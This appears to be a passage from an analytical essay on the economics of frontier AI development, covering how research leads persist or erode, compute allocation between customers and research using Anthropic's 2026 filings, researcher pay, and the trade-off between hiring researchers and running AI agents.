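The model also assumes that safety work always reduces a team's lead and that a single winner determines the whole outcome. A company that sells to businesses has another reason to be careful, because an unreliable AI model can lose it customers. Rivalry can still offset part of a safety rule's benefit. In Gan's example, raising the safety share of compute at every lab from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the labs also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%.

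### How large a lead faster research buys

Suppose two labs have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and each gains 15 points a year, close to the frontier's recent pace. If one lab then becomes 1.3 times as fast, it gains 19.5 points a year. After twelve months at that rate it leads by 4.5 points, and its rival, still gaining 15 points a year, needs another 3.6 months to reach the score the leader has at that point.

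The factor of 1.3 measures acceleration, not uplift. At Todd's estimate of 1.2, the lead would be 3 points, or 2.4 months, but only if the rival had no AI tools of its own.

A lab that is ahead might also extend its lead because its researchers work with better models. Suppose each point of lead adds 2% of the ordinary pace, or 0.3 points a year, to the leader's speed. After one year, the lead is 5.2 points, or 4.2 months of the rival's progress, which is only slightly more than it would be without this feedback. After three years, it is 21.9 points instead of 13.5.

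The rival can also learn from the leader. If imitation closes the gap at a rate of 15% a month, it changes the result much more than the feedback did.

| Years since the speed-up | Lead at a constant 1.3 times the speed | Lead when it also adds speed | Lead when it adds speed and the rival imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 5.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 9.0 points | 12.3 points | 2.9 points |
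| 3 | 13.5 points | 21.9 points | 3.0 points |

The last column follows from three effects on the lead each year. Faster research adds 4.5 points, each point of existing lead adds another 0.3, and imitation removes 1.8 for each point of lead. These effects balance when the lead is 3 points. If imitation removed less than 0.3 points a year for each point of lead, the lead would grow without limit.

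Once the gap stops growing, both labs improve by 20.4 points a year. The slower lab is then improving 36% faster than before, even though it is no better at original research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models networks of labs, makes a related distinction between investment, which speeds up each lab, and the transfer of improvements between labs, which changes how strongly progress leads to further progress across the whole group.

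The 2% and 15% figures are assumptions. The lead has changed often, which suggests that catching up has so far been the stronger force, although staggered release dates explain some of the changes.

### How rivals catch up

Competitors learn some of a lab's methods from its published research. Even a product announcement shows them that an approach works, which saves them from testing others. People who change employers bring what they know, including which experiments failed. Labs may also make the same discovery independently, since they work on similar problems with similar tools.

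In 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Several doubted that a lab could hold on to an advantage even if it kept its best models to itself, citing staff moves, espionage and parallel discovery.

A lab can use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to copy a leading model's behavior without knowing how it was built. It can ask the leading model many thousands of questions and use the answers as training examples. This can bring the lab closer to the leader at lower cost, but a lab that relies on distillation alone would tend to stay behind, because it doesn't learn the leader's training methods or what the leader is working on next.

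Developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Epoch AI put the best of them about four months behind the frontier in 2026, which is 5 points at a rate of 15 points a year. In the first calculation above, a year of research at 1.3 times the speed produced a lead of only 4.5 points. If the lab then stopped improving, open-weight models would match it in roughly the time its closed rival would need.

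Competition from open-weight models limits what a lab can charge, because customers won't pay much extra for abilities they can get for the cost of running a free model. A lab can charge more than the four-month gap suggests if an open-weight model scores well on tests but is less reliable in daily work, or if customers also pay for support and security.

### Why leaks make secrecy attractive

Spillovers reduce the reward for research. If half of each lab's research leaks to the other in the earlier contest for a prize of 100, a lab that spends 10 adds 10 to its own effort and 5 to its rival's. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, including what it has learned from the other.

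Each lab now spends 8.3, a third of the original 25. Their chances of winning are still even, so each expects a profit of 41.7. The leaks save both labs money because research now gives a lab less of an advantage over its rival.

Suppose that A stops its own leaks. It then has the 8.3 of research it paid for plus 4.2 that it learns from B, while B has only its own 8.3. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% without any extra research, so A would pay up to 10 for secrecy. B has the same incentive. Once both have stopped their leaks, they are back in the original contest, where each spends 25 and expects a net gain of only 25. Secrecy therefore resembles breaking the spending agreement, because each lab gains by doing it first but both end up worse off if they both do it.

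Secrecy also raises the amount of research in this example. Each lab benefits from 12.5 units of effort with leaks and 25 without them. In the ECI calculation, by contrast, imitation made the slower lab faster, because the labs didn't cut their own research in response. Whether leaks speed up or slow down research in practice depends on how strongly labs' budgets respond to them.

Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capabilities findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so rivalry no longer gives them a reason to speed up, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Even a short delay before publication would restore some of the incentive to race.

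A lab can keep its methods secret and lose few sales, because customers are buying the model, but it gives up revenue if it withholds the model itself. RAND expected companies to guard what they learned from automating research, as OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1.

Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to use models capable of AI research only internally, and four expected labs to release them publicly. The most common reason for keeping them internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would help competitors do research too. The main argument for release, mentioned in 10, was that labs need revenue and have to satisfy investors. One interviewee described a compromise in which a lab keeps its largest model private and sells cheaper models distilled from it, so that rivals can copy only the cheaper ones. Only 25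 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the reasons they gave are more informative than the counts.

In 2025, researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought labs were unlikely to be hiding much better models. Most believed that the best internal models were just one release ahead of the public ones, because a lab's valuation depends on investors believing in its technical edge. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought warned that this could change once internal AI systems drive most research. In the ECI example, selling a model is probably worth more than hiding it if a point of lead adds 2% to research speed, but hiding it could be the better investment if a point added 20%.

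Secrecy also makes agreements harder to keep. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm gains more by breaking a shared commitment to go slowly.

### One prize or many

The simple contest has one winner, but in frontier AI no lab has kept the lead for long. Labs may be better described as dividing the market in proportion to their efforts. Dickson et al. (2018) point out in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* that the same model can describe either a chance of winning the whole prize or a certain share of it. A lab that cares only about expected profit values a 50% chance of 100 the same as a certain 50, so it still spends 25. But the certain 50 is much safer for a lab with large fixed payments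 for compute.

Splitting the prize into smaller ones doesn't reduce total spending either. If the labs compete in eight contests a year, each for a prize of 12.5, each lab spends about 3.1 on every contest and 25 over the year, as before. But if winning one contest helps a lab win the next, both labs spend more on the current contest than they would for its revenue alone, because the prize also includes that advantage.

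The advantage from a typical lead seems modest today. In Gan's example, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. At the same rate, a seven-week lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 36%. Gan did not estimate that rate from data, but the example shows how a market can reward speed without the first lab to arrive taking the whole market.

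Labs' expectations about the future may affect their spending more than what a lead earns them now. In six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers worried that the first organization to automate AI research could advance too fast for anyone to catch up, and one described this as winner-take-all. If a lab thinks its next lead has a 10% chance of lasting, and a lasting lead is worth 20 ordinary ones, the expected prize is 0.9 + 2, or 2.9 ordinary leads. In the simple contest, spending rises in proportion to the prize, so the possibility of a lasting lead can nearly triple what both labs spend on a model, even though the lead from any particular model probably won't last.

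The evidence so far favors models of competition in which several firms can make money, followers can overtake the leader, and rivals try hardest when they are nearly level. It gives little support to models in which a small lead ends the race. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a system powerful enough to settle the competition, which no one has built yet. The lead has changed often since 2024, but that doesn't rule out such a system, because people still directed most of the research during that period, and having a better AI model did little to help a lab develop the next one faster.

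## How labs divide computing power between customers and research

A lab that wants to finish its next model sooner often has to divert chips from serving customers. It can use the same chips to serve customers, train the next model, test new ideas or run coding agents for its staff. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

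SpaceX, which owns data centers and develops the Grok models, faces a simpler version of the same choice. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it can use its chips for its own AI products or rent them to other companies (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May 2026 it agreed to rent some to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX trained Grok on those chips instead, the real cost would include the lost rent.

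### The last dollar in each use

A lab gets the most from its chips when the last dollar it spends on computing power for research brings the same expected return as the last dollar it spends on serving customers. If the last dollar spent on research is expected to return more, the lab gains by moving chips from customers to research until the two returns are equal.

Suppose a lab has ten equal blocks of chips. Each extra block it gives to customers or research is worth less than the one before, because the lab serves its most valuable customers and runs its most promising experiments first.

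| Blocks in this use | Value the last block adds by serving customers | Value the last block adds in research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million a month | $40 million a month |
| 2 | $24 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $19 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $17 million |
| 5 | $12 million | $13 million |
| 6 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 7 | $8 million | $8 million |

The lab does best with five blocks in each use. If it moved one more block to customers, it would gain $10 million from customers and lose $13 million from research. The five blocks that serve customers bring in an average of $20 million each, but the decision depends on what the last one adds, which is only $12 million.

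The customer column is fairly easy to fill in, because a lab knows its prices and receives the money within weeks, but the research column is mostly guesswork. Suppose the fifth research block runs a set of experiments with a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $150 million a year from now. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the expected gain is worth about $13.3 million today, slightly more than the $12 million from customers. If the chance is really 8%, the gain is worth only $10.6 million and the chips should go to customers. Nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from an 8% one, and the $150 million figure also depends on a guess about what rivals will have released by then.

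Labs may not compare the two uses from day to day. A reader commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk claims that research teams at the top labs get a compute budget in advance and queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. An unsourced comment is weak evidence, but such a system would make sense when returns are this hard to estimate. The lab would apply the rule when it sets budgets, so if demand changed between budgets, some chips could stay assigned to the less valuable use for months.

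### What Anthropic spent

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence outsiders have of how a lab makes this choice. The company divides its compute costs among three accounting lines: cost of revenue, which covers serving paying customers; research and development; and sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware used these lines to estimate the split between customers and research.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
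|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

The last row is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum, because if any of the money in those two rows paid for something other than compute, more of the bill would be left for research.

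On these figures, research and internal use made up at least 51% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Total compute spending grew by $6.6 billion over that year. About 71% of the increase went to research and about 21% to serving paying customers, although revenue rose fourteenfold.

Anthropic's research spending was also large compared with its losses. The company lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, and could have broken even by cutting research compute by about 12%.

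If the first-half share of 27% still applied in the third quarter, the 10% saving in serving costs from the earlier example would be worth about $270 million a quarter instead of $500 million.

### What one more dollar of service would earn

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. At the same rate, the $5.93 billion it spent on research would have brought in another $40 billion if it had gone to serving customers instead.

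It almost certainly would not have. The $6.80 is an average over everything Anthropic sold, like the $20 million in the example above. What another dollar would earn depends on the elasticity of revenue to serving compute, or how strongly revenue responds to more of it:

revenue from one more dollar = elasticity × average revenue per dollar.

The next dollar brings in about $3.40 if the elasticity is 0.5 and about $1.40 if it is 0.2, and part of that $1.40 goes to fees for the cloud companies that resell Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the elasticity, and Anthropic may not know it precisely.

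There is reason to think it is below one, because to sell much more, a lab usually has to lower its prices or find customers who need the product less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Over the same period, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and total compute spending by about $4.3 billion. Each added dollar of compute spending came with about $1.25 of added revenue, compared with an average of $2.08 of revenue per dollar the quarter before. This shows that revenue per added dollar can be far from the average. It doesn't measure the return on serving customers, because the spending covers all uses of compute, including research that hasn't paid off yet.

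Unmet demand is a good argument for a higher elasticity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If customers are waiting to buy at the current price, another dollar spent on serving them could earn nearly as much as the average dollar until that demand is met. The elasticity could then be close to one for a small increase in capacity and much lower for a tripling.

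The average also depends on past research. Customers paid Anthropic $16.29 billion because it had good models, which it had paid to develop in earlier periods. A lab that moved all its chips to customers would keep earning at a high rate for a while, then lose sales as its rivals' models improved.

### What the research share reveals

Under the rule, a lab's split of compute depends on customer demand as well as on what it expects from research. Anthropic gives research more than twice as much compute as customers, but this doesn't imply that it expects research to be twice as valuable. In the ten-block example, suppose demand is weaker, so that the third block for customers adds $11 million and the fourth only $7 million. The lab would now put seven blocks into research and three into service, raising research from 50% to 70% of its compute without any change in its expectations about research.

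Anthropic's short-term compute rentals in the third quarter are better evidence of how much it values research than the share of its compute that goes to research. It spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on this expensive capacity, even though it could have served more customers by cutting experiments instead. This suggests it expected even its least promising experiments to be worth more than the high rental price.

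This inference assumes that Anthropic could have moved the chips. If managers had fixed the research budgets months earlier, or if the research chips were badly suited to serving customers, renting might have been the only quick way to meet extra demand. Anthropic also hasn't said how it divided its third-quarter compute. A company with a public mission may also value some research, such as safety tests, for reasons other than profit.

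### Experiments and final training runs

The $5.93 billion covers everything from training the next Claude to running the agents that write code for Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown. The most detailed estimate is the one mentioned earlier for OpenAI in 2024, which puts final training runs at only about 10% of research compute.

To get this figure, Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released or published from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. These estimates exclude the practice runs that labs use to reduce the risk of a large run failing. The other 90% is everything left over, including synthetic data and basic research as well as experiments in the narrow sense.

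The press reports were based on OpenAI's projections. They put its 2024 research compute at $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", though Epoch AI notes that the second item's meaning is unclear. Leaving it out would reduce the total by a quarter, but final training runs would still be a small share of the total.

Other developers seem to follow the same pattern. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026. Because they publish most of their models, Epoch AI could estimate the cost of the final runs, which took a minority of research compute at both companies. Cunningham and colleagues also list a similar estimate for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI, so the pattern doesn't depend on an enormous budget.

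None of these estimates describes a frontier lab in late 2026, when agents do far more of the work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that a leading lab would eventually use about 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for generating training data, but only 5–10% for running the AI researchers themselves. If that is right, a lab could run enough agents to do most of its research without taking many chips from customers. The agents' experiments would need more chips than the agents themselves.

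The split affects where a lab should look for savings. If OpenAI's 2024 proportions applied to Anthropic's $5.93 billion, final runs would have cost about $0.6 billion and everything else about $5.3 billion. Making final runs 10% cheaper would save about $60 million in half a year, while avoiding 10% of the other work, for instance by dropping poor ideas earlier, would save about $530 million.

### From revenue to more compute

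Research spending can fund more research, because a better model brings in more revenue, which buys compute that helps to produce a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and consider it obvious that it already operates within individual AI companies. They expect it to be slower than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms, because companies have to turn the money into data centers first.

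Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $15.1 billion higher than a year earlier, and its compute spending was $6.6 billion higher. In principle, the added revenue could have covered all the added compute, with more than half left for other costs. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, reports that Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, compared with using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

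As of the 10 November filing, Anthropic had $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Unless sales keep growing, compute alone would cost more than the company's entire revenue.

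Outside capital covers the shortfall while a lab waits for that growth. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, so most of the money from earlier investors remained in reserve for future bills. The company's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though existing shareholders received some of it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

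All six of those companies make chips or rent them out, so some of the money they invest will come back to them as payment for compute. Critics call such arrangements circular. These deals get chips to a lab before it has the revenue to pay for them, but they also tie its suppliers' financial success to its own.

Lenders also help finance computing power. Hindustan Times describes one type of deal in which a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October 2026.

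Borrowing lets a lab order compute before it has earned the revenue to pay for it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's buildout and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

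Even a lab with enough money can't always get chips when it wants them. Anthropic's cloud partners increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Poor sales of a model can also lower a lab's revenue and valuation together, just when the lab needs new capital to pay for chips it has already ordered.

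### Paying for chips before knowing the demand

Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. In spring 2026 it was using capacity ordered in late 2024 or 2025, based on forecasts from that time. Sales grew much faster than the fixed supply of chips, and Anthropic says this explains much of the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute, from 40 cents to $2.08. A lab could see the same rise without improving its methods if more customers arrived than it had planned for.

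Long contracts also change what it costs a lab to use a chip. Suppose a lab must pay $10 million a month for a block of chips whether it uses them or not. If demand is weak and customers would bring in at most $4 million, an experiment with an expected value of $6 million is the best use of the block, even though it would not have justified renting the block in the first place. Because research can use capacity that customers don't want, a lab with many promising experiments waiting loses less when it overestimates customer demand.

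In a shortage, the same experiment becomes expensive. If the lab has to rent another block of chips for $15 million to serve the customers displaced by the experiment, the experiment should be worth at least that much. The chips are now worth more than their contract price, even though that price hasn't changed.

A lab has more choice when it can cancel a contract for chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, but it can't escape its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the same way. Once those periods end, Anthropic can decide every few months whether its experiments are worth the rent on the SpaceX chips. It has to pay for the other chips anyway, so it can only choose how best to use them.

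If better software let Anthropic get 10% more work from the computing capacity it must pay for in the year to September 2027, the gain would be equivalent to about $7 billion of compute. A lab that rented all its capacity by the month could get a similar gain by renting less. Because Anthropic must pay either way, it would benefit only if it had useful work for the freed chips, whether for customers or for research.

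Anthropic needs its last dollar of compute to bring back more than a dollar, allowing for risk and delay. It has to judge this more than a year in advance, which is dangerous. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed, sets a harder test, arguing that Anthropic must show that each additional dollar of compute creates more commercial value than the one before. But returns can fall with each dollar and still leave a profit, as in the ten-block example.

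### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments because they drew on different drafts of the prospectus and counted different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Expected spending over a decade in an early confidential draft |
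| Over $600 billion | *The Wall Street Journal*, October | About $450 billion of cloud agreements and over $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | All deals with stated or estimated amounts in the first public filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All signed purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

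The gap between $600 billion and $800 billion comes mainly from payments that Anthropic expects to make but hasn't fixed in dollars. Tom's Hardware counted $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031, and about $20 billion for chips from AMD. Without these, its total is about $637 billion. The *Journal* appears to have listed the Google-designed chips separately as up to $150 billion of possible further deals. About half of the remaining $27 billion comes from a Microsoft contract that grew from $31 billion in the earlier draft to $44.9 billion.

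Anthropic's own total isn't a later version of the $800 billion figure either. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion leaves out $150–175 billion of likely payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. With those included, Anthropic may pay a little over $1 trillion. The closest match in the October filing is therefore the $637 billion. Much of the difference must come from deals that Anthropic had mentioned without describing, or had signed or enlarged since. For example, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

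Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion. About $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Reuters found that about 80% of the spending in the early draft of the filing was non-cancellable or due regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so the remainder could still shrink if demand is lower than expected.

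### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and would spend about $29 billion for the year if its fourth-quarter spending matched the third quarter's.

Leaked accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its total costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats these figures as reported rather than filed. Together with Epoch AI's estimate, they imply that OpenAI earned about 78 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in 2025. Anthropic earned about 63 cents that year, from revenue of $4.6 billion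 and compute spending of $7.3 billion. The two companies' ratios were therefore much closer in 2025 than a comparison of OpenAI's 78 cents with Anthropic's $2.08 in the spring of 2026 would suggest.

Google and Meta are harder to compare because their chips also run search, advertising and social networks. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and a researcher at Epoch AI had no good estimate even of the total that each of the five best-resourced frontier developers uses. Google can also rent its chips to a rival, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cannot do. The $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to Google's cloud business is a rough guide to what Google gives up when it keeps chips for its own research. But Google is short of capacity too, and rents some from SpaceX.

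## Hiring researchers and handing their work to AI agents

A lab that sets aside chips for research needs someone to decide how to use them. It can hire people, hand some of the work to AI agents, or do both. An agent can now save a researcher hours of writing code for an experiment, but labs still rely mainly on people to choose experiments and judge the results. Each agent a lab adds gives those people more results to judge.

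### Why a few researchers earn so much

Much of what outsiders know about ordinary pay comes from work visa applications, in which American employers must state a salary. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, from July 2025, lists salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was paying four people $450,000 to $500,000. These figures leave out stock, which can be worth far more. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly 16-fold between March 2025 and May 2026, so $1 million of its stock could have grown to nearly $16 million, before dilution by new shares.

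The largest known offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025, though the evidence for them is mostly second-hand. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. *The New York Times* reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old researcher who had turned down half as much. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Because that price included the stake, it can't be used to work out how much Meta valued Wang.

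Rivals then paid to keep their own people. In August 2025, OpenAI promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses in installments over two years, reportedly worth millions of dollars for some. Installments help a lab keep staff if anyone who leaves early gives up the remaining payments.

The high cost of compute helps explain such sums. Suppose two researchers each run $100 million of experiments a year. One finds one improvement per ten experiments, and the other finds one per eight. The first would need to run 25% more experiments to match the second's results, costing another $25 million, so the lab should be willing to pay the second researcher up to $25 million more. If each ran only $1 million of experiments, the same difference in judgment would be worth $250,000.

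At its pace in early 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $12 billion a year on compute for research and internal use. A researcher whose choices saved half a percent of that would save about $59 million a year, close to the $62.5 million a year in the offer the *Times* reported. A year earlier, half a percent of Anthropic's spending would have been only about $12 million. Meta's budget is different, but its four-year offer in 2025 was partly a bet on how much compute the researcher would later control.

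Ideas also vary widely in value. One of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, a PhD student, argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter a great deal, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Good judgment is therefore valuable but hard to recognize. A lab would need to see about 2,500 experiments from each of the two researchers above to be fairly sure which was better, and it will usually have far fewer. Researchers' past results also depend on their colleagues and access to chips. Labs therefore have to bid largely on reputation, and the highest bidder is often the one that has overestimated the candidate most.

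### Why labs hire from one another

A lab gains more by hiring a researcher from a rival than by hiring an equally good one from a university, because the rival also gets weaker. Suppose the two equal labs in the earlier contest are competing for a $10 billion prize, and one researcher provides 1% of her lab's research effort, which very few people in a large lab could. If the other lab hires someone just as good from a university, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.25%, which is worth $25 million. If it hires her instead, its own effort rises by 1% and its rival's falls by 1%, so its chance rises to 50.5%, which is worth $50 million.

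Her current lab would lose the same $50 million if she left, so it should be willing to pay that much to keep her. Bidding can push her pay close to $50 million whether or not she moves, leaving the winning lab with little of the gain.

She would also take her knowledge with her. Labs in California can do little to prevent this by contract, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, though it does protect trade secrets. Their main ways to keep people are pay, stock that staff lose by leaving early, and interesting work.

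Labs can also lose staff to their customers. PYMNTS reported that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had hired Boris Cherny, who led the development of Anthropic's Claude Code, and Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager. Anysphere was one of Anthropic's biggest customers and depended on its models, but Cursor also competed with Claude Code. Cherny and Wu returned to Anthropic about two weeks later.

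### Why labs want agents to do the work

Higher pay moves researchers between labs much faster than it produces new researchers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year. Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If research staff grew as fast as the whole company, each researcher had roughly 1.8 times as much compute to use as a year before.

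It takes years to train a researcher, and the lab gets one person. Once a model can do a task, a lab with enough chips can run a thousand copies of it and move them to other work within days. Unlike employees, the copies can't leave for a competitor. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy may miss an error that another made. A thousand copies also don't bring the variety of views that a thousand people would.

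Researchers themselves have reason to hand work to agents, because much of it is tedious. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in the company's API, the service through which customers' software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done otherwise, so in this case the agents didn't replace a hire.

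The change also has drawbacks for staff. One Anthropic employee missed the small favors that colleagues used to ask of one another, now that Claude is quicker. Another felt that, on days when everything worked, nothing they did mattered. A professor who spoke to Field and colleagues expected companies to go further and try to remove people from the process once people become the bottleneck.

### What agents do inside a lab

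Anthropic's staff use Claude to write and review code, run experiments, produce and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. For a large job, one agent can split the work into parts, start other agents on them, and combine their results. The person in charge sets the goal and may see only the combined result.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the machines. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude decides whether each session succeeded, so the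 figure depends on how well Claude judges its own work.

Agents do best when someone else has defined success. Before each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. How much faster the code can get depends on how inefficient it was to begin with, so these results are no reason to expect a similar speed-up in real training. They are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

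Anthropic also let agents run an entire research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model would score 80% if it had learned from correct answers. The aim is to get the strong model as close to 80% as possible with only the weak model's help. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, which would mean a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and closed 97% of the gap, which would mean 79.4%. They worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. At a salary of $500,000 each, two researchers cost about $19,000 a week, so the two attempts may have cost about the same.

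However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Deciding what to measure is a large part of most research, and agents would lose the advantage of being able to try hundreds of ideas if they had no fixed score to test them against.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These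 results suggest that always following the model would beat the researcher only if at least about two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. A second opinion from the model can still help if the researcher can recognize when it is better.

### One more researcher or more agents

The choice between hiring and automating depends heavily on how long people take to check the agents' work. A lab with ten researchers, each working 2,000 hours a year, might have another $2 million a year to spend on the team. That is enough to hire one more researcher, including stock. Agent work in Anthropic's supervision project cost about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, $2 million would buy roughly 89,000 hours of agent work, about 44 times the hours the new hire would work.

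Most of those hours will be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's time. If an average hour of agent work, counting the failures, saves the team six minutes, the agents save about 8,900 hours a year. That is equivalent to 4.4 extra researchers, compared with one from the hire. But the team also has to read what the agents produce, which reduces the saving.

| Time to review an hour of agent work | Net gain from $2 million of agents | Gain from one more researcher | Better choice |
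|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 researchers | 1 researcher | Agents |
| 2 minutes | 3.0 | 1 | Agents |
| 3 minutes | 2.2 | 1 | Agents |
| 4 minutes | 1.5 | 1 | Agents |
| 5 minutes | 0.7 | 1 | Researcher |
| 6 minutes | 0 | 1 | Researcher |

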